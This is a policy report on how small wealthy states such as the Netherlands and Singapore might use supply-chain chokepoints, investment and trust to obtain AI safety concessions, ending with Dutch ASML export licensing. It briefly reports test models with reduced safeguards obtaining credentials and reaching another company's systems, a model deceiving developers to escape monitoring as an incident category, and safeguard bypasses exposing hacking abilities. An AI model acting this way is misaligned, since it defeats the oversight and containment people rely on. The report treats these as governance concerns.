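# What leverage small wealthy states have over frontier AI safety

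## Frontier AI, small wealthy states and the meaning of leverage

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can do many kinds of work, from writing software to summarising contracts. The companies that train them are called frontier developers, and other companies build products on the models. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their Chinese competitors include Moonshot AI and Alibaba. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it. Small rich countries such as Singapore, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) deal with the industry as customers, suppliers, landlords or investors, while companies elsewhere make the main safety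 decisions.

The frontier moves as models improve, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have turned to the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. But size is an imperfect guide to ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which performs comparably to the far larger Grok 4 on several standard tests. It has nearly ninety times fewer parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and its performance is largely due to careful selection of training data.

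The safety risks at issue are misuse and loss of human control. A model can do the work of skilled hackers in a cyber attack. In 2025, for example, a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. A model could also supply the expertise an attacker lacks to make or spread a pathogen. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down a system.

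A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product that runs on the model inherits them, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A hospital in Oslo that buys an AI service therefore also gets the results of choices a developer made in California months earlier. The hospital can restrict how its staff use the service, but it has no say in what the underlying model can do.

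### From lithography machine to user

The hardware supply chain for an AI model starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced of these machines, and Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, counts it among the key bottlenecks in chip fabrication. Chip factories buy the machines and use them to make processors that other companies design. Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity by Stanford HAI's count, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip.

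Finished chips go into servers, which cross several borders before use. Singapore has a large part in this trade. The credit insurer Atradius lists it with China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea among the largest exporters of AI-enabling goods. The Netherlands ranks eleventh worldwide, mostly because of ASML.

The servers are housed in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Singapore has more than 70 data centres and over 25 undersea cables, according to *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The UAE is investing more heavily in this step, with the Stargate data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. Switzerland has Alps, a supercomputer for scientific research that is among the most powerful in the world.

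The developer trains the model in a data centre, running vast amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters, or weights, until it performs well. Most American developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Others, now mainly Chinese companies, publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models independently. A developer can change or withdraw an internet service at any time but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so any influence over an open-weight model has to come before its release.

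Norway matters mainly as an investor. Its sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, holds shares in large listed companies around the world, including the American companies that design AI chips and run data centres.

A country's place in the AI supply chain does not by itself give its government control, as Liu and Turobov (2026) stress in *AI supply chain country report*. They divide the chain into 137 elements and record which ones each country's companies supply and which take place on its soil. Swiss-headquartered companies supply nine elements, but only one takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam's companies supply one, while four take place on its territory. Whichever link it has, a state also needs some legal or contractual hold to exercise control, such as an export law, a shareholding or a clause in a lease. The Dutch position is unusually strong because ASML is headquartered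 and builds its machines in the Netherlands.

Governments also overlook positions they hold. Liu and Turobov compared the chain with 117 policy documents and found that the documents never mentioned a third of its elements, while about a third of all references were to just four: public subsidy, standards bodies, data hosting and national datasets. An adviser who starts from the national AI strategy may therefore miss a domestic supplier of a material or component that foreign chip factories would struggle to replace.

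### Who has the compute

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have received roughly 18%.

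The American share is still growing. The United States accounted for 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but it relies more on weaker chips, and American export controls limit what it can buy.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the two countries' combined share at about 90%, but that figure describes who controls the computing power behind frontier systems, whereas Epoch AI tracks where chips arrive. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of the hardware in a state that hosts data centres may therefore belong to a company that answers first to the US government.

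The world's AI compute also grows so quickly that a fixed investment buys a shrinking share of it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new capacity doubles about every nine months. If a state buys 1% of the world's new AI compute this quarter, the same amount bought eighteen months later will be only 0.25% of the new supply. Few small states can keep pace for long, which is one reason why owning computers is a weak basis for influence over the leading AI companies.

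### Which states are small and wealthy

In this report, a small wealthy state has a high income per person, a small population and no frontier AI developer. No official threshold exists. The five main examples range from Norway, with five to six million people, to the Netherlands, with about eighteen million.

"Middle power" is a looser and wider term. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on its meaning, and some writers on AI use it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues instead define it by a country's position in the AI economy. Their AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate the creation of frontier models. But its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some power over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. They count a country as hosting a frontier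 developer if any company headquartered there has trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates put the models of France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below that threshold, so both countries count as middle powers.

The resulting sample of twenty jurisdictions includes Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE, but also India, Brazil, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria. Schwab and colleagues deliberately left wealth out of the definition because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. The small wealthy states have different leverage from the other countries. India or Germany can threaten to close a market that matters to a developer, whereas losing every customer in Singapore would barely reduce a developer's revenue. The small wealthy states have money, good infrastructure and, in a few cases, a specialised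 industry that larger countries depend on. They also rely on larger powers for security, markets and technology, which exposes them to coercion. RSIS cites China's dispute with Lithuania in 2022 and the blockade of Qatar in 2017 as examples.

A middle power of any size can license, inspect, tax or shut down a company that works on its territory. But if a company trains its model in Texas, the Norwegian or Singaporean authorities have no site to inspect and no permit to revoke. They can act only when someone offers the finished model to local users, and by then the developer has already settled what the model can do. Consistent with this, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the European Union that puts a model developer under a binding duty to evaluate its model. Of the five small states, only the Netherlands belongs to the EU, and it shares the Union's powers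 with 26 other governments.

### Leverage and counter-leverage

A state without authority over a developer has to rely on leverage, which is the ability to change what another party does by giving or withholding something that party wants. Importance alone does not give a country leverage. A country that hosts a vital factory has none if its government cannot stop deliveries or would never dare to.

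The most familiar kind of leverage is withholding something another party needs. The only mechanic in a valley can refuse to service a delivery firm's vans until the firm replaces their worn brakes, and this works as long as the firm can't use another mechanic. The Dutch government is in a similar position when it decides whether ASML may export a machine, although the chip factory that wants the machine is at least two steps away from the AI developer whose conduct is at stake.

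The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have studied this kind of power in financial messaging and the internet, where a state at the hub of a network can cut others off. Woodward and Rogoyski apply their work to AI and warn that coercion encourages its targets to find alternatives. They draw a parallel with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and that possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. A small state that cuts off a supply should expect its customers to start looking for a replacement right away.

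Small states can also gain leverage by offering AI companies something they want in return for meeting safety conditions. The UAE can offer sites for data centres, and Singapore can offer one of the best-connected locations in Asia. RSIS reports that Google has committed over $850 million to Singapore and that Amazon's cloud division is investing a further S$12 billion (about $9.4 billion) by 2028. In its view, the deeper a small state embeds itself in the industry, the greater its bargaining power. That holds only while rivals cannot match the offer. A company may decline the conditions, and probably will if another country offers the same without them. Ireland and Sweden are courting the same investment.

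A third kind of leverage comes from a state being trusted by parties that distrust each other. Both may accept its measurements when neither would accept the other's. The state cannot force them to agree, but it can influence which facts they argue about. Singapore is the obvious candidate for this role in AI, since it hosts large American and Chinese technology companies and has a public institute that tests AI models. This trust is hard to combine with withholding technology. The Netherlands restricts what ASML may sell to China and in June 2026 joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, so it would have trouble presenting itself to Beijing as neutral.

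Counter-leverage is what the other party can withhold or impose in return. If the delivery firm owns the mechanic's garage, it can respond to the refusal by raising the rent. The investments that give Singapore some bargaining power also give Google and Amazon counter-leverage, because they can build their next data centre elsewhere.

Governments hold a stronger form of this leverage. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to make its Mythos and Fable models available to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Reports linked the order to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards, which exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses and government offices in allied countries losing access without warning or any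 contractual remedy. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. No small state had provoked the order, but officials in every country that depends on American models now know that the US government can cut off access within days, and they must consider that before threatening to withhold anything themselves.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, recommends four ways for such states to gain more control over AI: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with the US or China, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries. Specialising gives a state something to withhold, and hedging leaves it less exposed if a supplier cuts it off. Alignment may secure access to chips and models, but a state that sides with Washington to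 get them loses some of Beijing's trust, which it would need to act as a go-between.

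## Choosing a request and estimating whether it can be won

OpenAI or the White House can answer a general request for safer AI politely without changing anything. A government therefore needs to ask for a specific change in behaviour that the other side can grant or refuse. It also needs a rough estimate of whether what it can offer or withhold is worth more to the other side than refusing. It needs both before it chooses a route, because a threat strong enough to obtain a copy of an incident report may be far too weak to delay a training run.

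### Requests in order of cost

Providing incident information burdens a developer least. The developer tells the state when something has gone seriously wrong, usually within a set number of days. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, shows how precise such a request can be. It counts four things as critical safety incidents: unauthorised access to a model's weights (including theft or tampering), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The sponsors have since revised the bill.

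A case from July 2026 suggests why a foreign government would want such reports. OpenAI disclosed that it had been running several models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, and that they had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to seal the environment. The incident happened before any release, so rules about products on sale would not have covered it.

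Giving testers access is a greater burden on the developer, which has to lend staff and computing time, show outsiders an unreleased product and perhaps wait for their results. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). A small state adds little delay if its testers work during those 30 days, but it is asking for much more if it wants its own month afterwards.

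Security standards come next. They protect the weights from theft and keep models under test away from outside systems, but they cost money all year round and slow researchers down. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte in *The Closing Window* (2026), which fits on a portable drive. A small state will also find it hard to check that a developer has kept its security promises unless it can send inspectors or see an auditor's report.

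Limits on certain uses reduce a developer's revenue. A developer might refuse to sell a model for mass surveillance, or withhold the model's hacking abilities from customers it has not vetted. Such limits can also bring a company into conflict with its own government. The research group Forethought says the US government threatened Anthropic after the company insisted that nobody use its models for mass surveillance, even where it is legal.

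A developer would lose the most from a slowdown or halt, since it holds back the product the developer plans to sell next. A company that stops alone also falls behind its competitors, so in practice the request goes to governments. Under the halt Barnett describes, states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold easier to evade, and let rival states verify all of this. A slowdown would need most of the same measures.

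The details of a request can change its place in this order. For example, a duty to report every minor fault within an hour would cost a developer more than a ban on a use that nobody pays for.

### What developers would do anyway

A concession counts as influence only if the developer would not have made it without the request. If Norway persuades a developer to publish a safety framework that California already requires it to publish, Norway gains publicity but doesn't change what the developer does.

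*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes two American state laws that set much of the baseline. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

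Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made further commitments on 29 September 2026 in a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Federal legislation could follow, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026) describes the terms more bluntly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saying that the companies should press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

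The baseline for pre-release testing is harder to establish. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House does not plan to publish its framework for vetting models, which only a select group of companies may see. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. A government in Singapore or Bern therefore cannot tell which dangers American testers have already looked for. It could ask a developer for that information, and answering would take much less work than a second round of tests.

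Some developers have also slowed down voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) models the training delay and estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small state that used its leverage to win a similar delay from one company might therefore gain less than a week, from a measure that a developer has already taken voluntarily.

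Developers' own proposals also suggest what they would concede with little resistance. OpenAI published a blueprint for US federal rules on 2 June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. OpenAI would struggle to argue that a duty is unworkable in Singapore if it has already recommended that duty in Washington. However, it may support a duty only if the law also binds its competitors.

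Some useful requests remain. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act and, according to Schwab and colleagues, found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. A small state could ask for both. It could also ask for copies of the reports that American authorities receive, though it would need an office to receive them. Switzerland and the UAE do not require serious AI incidents to be reported, and Singapore's framework recommends notification above a threshold it does not define.

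The baseline also differs between companies. No Chinese developer signed the September accord. When British and American government testers examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Requesting a safeguard that Anthropic would have installed anyway could therefore change what Moonshot AI does, if the request arrives before Moonshot AI publishes the weights.

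### Two conditions for leverage

Suppose a state threatens to withhold something unless a developer or a government, the target, grants its request. Let *v* be the value the target loses each month, *T* the number of months until it finds a replacement, and *C* the cost of conceding. The target has a reason to concede if

*v* × *T* > *C*

In words, refusing must cost the target more than agreeing. The state has its own sum to do. Let *L* be what it loses by withholding, *R* the harm from likely retaliation, and *G* what it gains from the concession over and above the baseline. The threat is worth carrying out if

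*L* + *R* < *G*

*L* and *R* matter even though a threat that works never has to be carried out, because the target will consider whether the state would go through with it. If doing so would hurt the state more than the concession would benefit it, the target can safely refuse.

The economist Albert Hirschman described the logic of the first condition in 1945. He argued that uneven dependence on trade creates political power, because a large state draws smaller partners into trading with it and then exploits their reliance (summarised in Akimitsu 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The same shipment is a bigger part of a small economy than of a large one, so an interruption usually hurts the small partner more. By this reasoning, Switzerland and Singapore should expect Washington to threaten them more often than they can threaten Washington.

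Farrell and Newman's work on network hubs shows how a small state can be an exception, because it can have jurisdiction over a hub. It can then cut others off from the hub (the chokepoint effect) or monitor what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Monitoring can make a request unnecessary. If a state's customs service records where AI chips go, for example, the government doesn't need to ask a company to disclose that information.

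An adviser estimating *v* should count the output that would stop without the item and ignore the item's price. Akimitsu points out that a specialised input often makes up so little of the final product's cost that even a steep price rise barely matters, but production stops without it. The state would therefore gain very little leverage by taxing the item but could gain a great deal by refusing to supply it.

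Market concentration is a first clue to *T*. Akimitsu measures it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares, which is 10,000 when there is only one supplier. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The most advanced lithography scores 10,000 and advanced chip packaging 8,100, but cloud platforms score 1,410. Customers of a country that hosts cloud servers can therefore switch suppliers far more easily than ASML's customers can.

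A high score does not guarantee a long wait for alternative supply. Gallium production scores close to 9,800 because China dominates it, but gallium is a by-product of processing aluminium ores, which are found in many countries. Other countries could build the capacity, and a threat to restrict supply would give them a reason to do so.

Retaliation is the hardest term to estimate because it need not involve AI. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that the United States could, for example, impose tariffs on unrelated goods, reduce intelligence sharing or put pressure on Europe over Ukraine. In a mild case of this, Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States that included data centres, and American negotiators later brought food safety standards into the talks. For a state that relies on American protection, *R* could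 easily exceed everything it earns from the AI industry.

*G* is also a problem, because safer models benefit everyone while the state alone bears *L* and *R*. Norway has less than a thousandth of the world's population, so a global benefit would have to be enormous before Norway's share of it outweighed a serious quarrel with Washington. The condition is easier to meet if the benefit stays in Norway, as with a warning sent directly to its cyber security agency, or if several states divide *L* and *R* among themselves.

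*C* includes precedent as well. If a developer gives Singapore's testers four weeks with a new model, Switzerland will probably ask for the same.

### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a small state leases a site to a developer for a data centre and supplies the electricity. The state threatens to end the lease unless its own testers get four weeks with each new model before release.

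If the developer refuses and loses the site, it would lose $40 million a month for the ten months it needs to replace the capacity, or $400 million in total. Accepting the tests would cost it $250 million, including the delay and the precedent they set, so it has a reason to agree. The state would lose $90 million in rent and tax before it found another tenant, and it expects $60 million of harm from retaliation. It values the test results at $200 million, which is more than the combined $150 million loss, so its threat is believable.

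If another country can offer a half-finished data centre and the developer could move in five months, refusing would cost the developer $200 million. That is less than the $250 million cost of conceding, so the developer would refuse, even though nothing has changed in the state that made the threat. The two costs are equal when moving takes 6.25 months ($250 million ÷ $40 million a month).

| Invented case | Target's loss from refusing | Target's cost of conceding | State's loss, with retaliation | State's gain | Result |
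|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement takes 10 months | $400m | $250m | $150m | $200m | Developer agrees |
| Replacement takes 5 months | $200m | $250m | $150m | $200m | Developer refuses |
| 10 months, but retaliation doubles | $400m | $250m | $210m | $200m | Threat is not believable |

The choice of request matters just as much. If the state asked only for incident reports, which would cost the developer $5 million, losing the site for four days would outweigh that cost. If it asked for a halt that cost the developer $20 billion, losing the site would outweigh that cost only if the developer could not replace it for 500 months, or more than 40 years.

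However, some threats are not sensible even when the request is easy to grant. Few people would believe that a government would close a data centre over a reporting form. It would do better to use something smaller, such as the timing of a planning permit, where its own loss would also be small.

A similar calculation applies when a state offers a developer a site in return for meeting a safety condition. The site has to be better than the developer's next-best option by more than the condition costs the developer, and the state has to gain more than the offer costs it. An offer is less likely than a threat to provoke retaliation.

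### Why leverage can shrink with time

A threat sets off a search for substitutes, which shortens *T* for the next threat, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that repeated coercion speeds up the search. A state may therefore get only one good use out of a chokepoint, which is a reason not to use it to demand something that California already requires.

Technical change also weakens controls that rely on chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would, in two years, need about 1,100 at the slowest rate and only three at the fastest. Chips that buyers already own, including smuggled ones, would then be enough for work that now requires a new shipment.

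Once a dangerous model exists, control becomes even harder. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but a small cluster can run the trained model, and no government can prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. A halt may therefore become impossible to obtain, whereas incident reports will still be useful in five years.

Forethought argues that if AI greatly strengthens the American economy and armed forces, other countries' contributions will matter less to Washington each year. An episode of the podcast High Variance with Leicht suggests that states may have only a few years to act.

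Leverage can grow too. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies are short of computing capacity to serve their users, and would value a country that could get a gigawatt data centre running within one to two years. While the shortage lasts, *v* goes up for anyone with spare electricity and quick permits. A government should therefore estimate the trend for its own asset before concluding that it must act now.

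### Whether to try at all

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that states outside the US and China should largely stop trying to shape how companies develop frontier models. The advice is for AI safety advocates, who Leicht thinks treat other countries mainly as a means of influencing American developers.

Leicht argues, in part, that such attempts fail. If a foreign rule became a serious burden, a developer could enlist the US government against it. The EU's AI Act may provide only slightly more transparency than SB 53. International agreements have no force when a major power objects, and Leicht sees no prospect of Washington letting others dictate its AI policy. Foreign rules for technology companies worked best when few politicians were paying attention, because officials could settle the details and companies had time to adapt. Now both AI and the foreign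 regulation of American companies are prominent political issues, and Leicht expects even a Democratic administration to resist foreign rules.

Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage but says that using it would be "economically suicidal". The organisations ControlAI and Conjecture have proposed that middle powers act together to force a halt. Leicht says they are honest about what that would take but judges the plan politically impossible.

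On this view, the attempts also do harm. Opponents in the United States can dismiss safety measures as European imports. Governments elsewhere stop listening to advisers who want them to use scarce bargaining power on a benefit for the whole world, which is the same difficulty as with *G*.

Leicht recommends that states prepare for deployment at home by investing in defences and planning for the economic shock. They are likely to face misuse early, because criminals will see rich and poorly defended populations as good targets. They also cannot tax a foreign developer to support the workers its models replace. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht adds that states that become strong by pursuing their own interests may regain influence over development later.

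The two-condition test supports much of Leicht's argument when a request demands a lot. A request for a halt fails both conditions for nearly any small state acting alone. The argument is weaker against requests that demand little, and the best reply to it is that preparing for deployment depends on knowing what is coming. A hospital system can patch its software before a new model reaches criminals only if someone has tested the model's hacking abilities and passed on the result. Incident reports and test findings are therefore part of the domestic preparation that Leicht recommends, and a state can justify asking for them on grounds of self-interest.

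Another objection in the reply concerns timing. Leicht wants states to grow strong first and seek influence later, which works only if they can still obtain something by then. Forethought argues that the United States needs its allies now because it could lose the race with China, and that they should press their demands while it does. But Forethought's plan mostly seeks access to frontier AI. A slowdown comes late among its demands, and Washington might well refuse it. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* likewise proposes that allies pool their chokepoints to bargain for access. If states have only enough leverage for one large request, they will have to choose between safety and access.

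Another reply relies on trust. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that because nobody can fully explain how AI systems work, authority moves to institutions that certify, audit and require disclosure. States with technical skill and room to manoeuvre between the great powers can supply those institutions. This is a plausible account of how Singapore could gain influence, but it does not show that a developer has changed a model because of that influence.

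The laws that countries have passed so far do not settle the dispute. Schwab and colleagues find that the twenty jurisdictions in their sample have already made the shift Leicht recommends, because most of their rules cover how people buy and use AI. Few of them outside the EU have tried to bind developers, so their laws provide little evidence that such attempts fail. They also have more to do domestically, since only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

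American policy has changed since Leicht's essay appeared in January 2026. The White House has asked developers for pre-release testing and obtained a promise of outside audits, so an ally's request to see the findings is no longer out of line with American policy. The secrecy around the vetting framework suggests the United States may still refuse.

Actual negotiations would provide the best test of Leicht's view. It would be weakened if a developer changed a test, a safeguard or a release date at a small state's request when no American rule or promise required it, and strengthened if even modest requests brought retaliation. Deals for access to models are also informative, because developers have commercial reasons to grant access. In June 2026 Leicht knew of no data-centre deal that guaranteed a host country equal access to frontier models, and thought the UAE had been in no position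 to ask for much beyond the chips. Chatham House credits the UAE with winning substantial concessions, including access to advanced models, but neither source mentions a safety condition.

Small states will be able to test their leverage with a modest request in 2027, once the six companies have their outside auditors. A state could ask one company, in confidence and without threats, for its auditor's findings on weight security and loss of control. If the company agreed, and had not planned to share the findings anyway, the state would have won something that Leicht's argument gives it little reason to seek. If several states asked and every company refused, they would have little reason to expect a more demanding request to succeed.

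## Licensing the machines that make advanced chips

The Netherlands has the strongest chokepoint of any small wealthy state. ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it needs a Dutch licence to send them to most of the factories that produce AI processors. Successive Dutch governments have used this power to hold back China's chip industry, largely at the request of the United States. None has publicly asked for a change in how AI developers behave in return for a licence.

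### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The factory etches the pattern into the wafer, adds another layer and starts again. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

*CD* = *k*₁ × *λ* / *NA*

*CD* is the size of the feature, *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA* measures how much light the optics gather. The factor *k*₁ depends on the rest of the process. If *k*₁ is 0.3, the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 nanometres, print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which reduces the feature size to about 12 nanometres, or 7 with the newest optics. A factory can get finer lines out of a DUV machine by printing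 one layer in several passes. Chinese chipmakers do this because they have no EUV machines, but every extra pass adds cost and makes errors more likely.

EUV light is hard to make and steer. To produce it, a laser has to hit droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company, is the sole supplier of those mirrors and has an exclusive arrangement with ASML. Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with ASML in DUV machines but do not sell EUV machines. A newcomer would have to reproduce the light source, the mirrors and a network of about 900 parts suppliers, while ASML spends €4.7 billion a year on research. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips.

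ASML sold only 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. It sold 327 lithography machines of all kinds in 2025, including 27 refurbished ones, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML's yearly figures since 2018 add up to about 300 EUV machines, so a year's production adds roughly a sixth to the number already delivered. The increase in capacity is closer to a fifth, because the current model processes 37% more wafers an hour than its predecessor.

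Given these numbers, a licence has a limited effect. The Dutch government controls the next fifth of the machines, but has much less control over those already in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

### How a licence decision works

EU Regulation 2021/821 sets the base rules for exporting dual-use goods, which are civilian products with possible military uses. An annex lists the goods that need authorisation to leave the Union. Under Article 9, a member state may also require authorisation for unlisted goods to protect human rights or public security, which includes preventing terrorism, but not to gain a commercial advantage.

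The Netherlands used Article 9 in 2023, when a ministerial regulation required a licence for the more advanced DUV machines. EUV machines already needed one. The government added older DUV models in 2024 and certain measuring and inspection systems in 2025. In November 2025 the EU moved some of these Dutch controls onto the common list, so all member states now require a licence for that equipment. ASML's paperwork did not change, but the Netherlands can no longer drop those requirements by itself.

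Licensing requirements also depend on the destination. A machine for Intel's factory in Ireland needs no export licence because it stays inside the EU. A standing EU authorisation covers most listed goods sent to the United States, Japan and a few other allies, so a Dutch minister who wanted to stop a machine bound for Arizona would probably need a further legal basis. Individual licensing decisions therefore matter most for China and for Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have their main factories.

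ASML applies for a licence from the Central Import and Export Office, a branch of Dutch customs, and names the buyer and the intended use. The office passes sensitive cases to the foreign ministry, where the minister for foreign trade is responsible for the decision. Under Article 15 of the EU regulation, the minister must weigh international commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk that the goods end up with someone else. Parliament can question the minister but does not vote on individual licences.

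The minister can grant a licence, with or without conditions, or refuse one, and can withdraw a licence after granting it. Shortly before the DUV rules took full effect in January 2024, the government partly withdrew a licence it had already granted for shipments to China. ASML can object to a decision and then go to court.

In March 2023 Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the controls should keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, prevent unwanted long-term dependence on other countries, and preserve the technological lead of the Netherlands and its allies. She did not list changing the conduct of AI developers as an aim.

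### Servicing and spare parts

EUV machines need constant servicing. ASML has around 10,000 customer-support staff, and servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. A government that blocked this work could affect all of the roughly 300 machines in use, whereas refusing licences for new machines affects only about 48 a year.

The law treats the items supplied in a service visit separately from the engineer's work. Spare parts and software updates sent from the Netherlands are exports, even if ASML sends the software over the internet, and each needs a licence if the control list covers it. An engineer's work counts as technical assistance, which needs authorisation under the EU regulation only if the authorities have told the provider that the equipment may be used for certain purposes, chiefly weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under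 an arms embargo. TSMC's production for Nvidia does not easily fit that category, so the Netherlands would probably have to pass new rules to stop ASML's engineers from visiting Taiwan.

Enforcement would also be awkward. ASML employs local engineers near its customers and now repairs more parts there, so a Dutch licence rule might not cover a Taiwanese engineer who fits a part from a Taiwanese warehouse. American law goes further by controlling people as well as goods. It limits what US citizens and residents may do to support advanced chip factories in China, even when the equipment comes from elsewhere.

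### Whether a licence could carry an AI safety condition

Suppose the minister let ASML ship a machine to TSMC only if AI developers let Dutch testers examine their models. The condition would bind ASML, and a signed end-use statement could extend it to TSMC, but neither company can make promises for a developer such as OpenAI. The developer is several contracts away from the licence, because TSMC's chips reach it through Nvidia and usually a cloud company.

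Each machine also serves many customers. It can print phone processors and AI processors on the same day, so the condition would delay Apple's chips over a dispute with an AI company.

The law gives the minister some discretion, since Article 15 covers all relevant considerations, including the intended use. In two German cases from 1995, *Werner* and *Leifer*, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that public security covers threats from abroad, including serious disturbances to foreign relations. A minister could argue that models able to help with cyber attacks or biological weapons threaten Dutch security, and that the chips make those models possible. But any restriction must also be proportionate. A judge would ask why the government had blocked equipment for a factory when it could have approached the developer or regulated the model's use in the Netherlands. Taiwan, South Korea and the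 United States could also challenge the measure at the World Trade Organization, where the Dutch would have to defend it on essential security grounds.

A narrower condition would have a better chance. It could require TSMC to report how many AI processors it makes each quarter and for which customers, which TSMC already knows and could disclose without anyone else's agreement. The reports would show the Dutch government how fast computing capacity was growing and who was buying it, which would help with security planning and, later, with checking any agreement to limit training. Reporting alone would not make a model safer. TSMC would also want a guarantee that the figures stayed confidential, to protect its customers' secrets.

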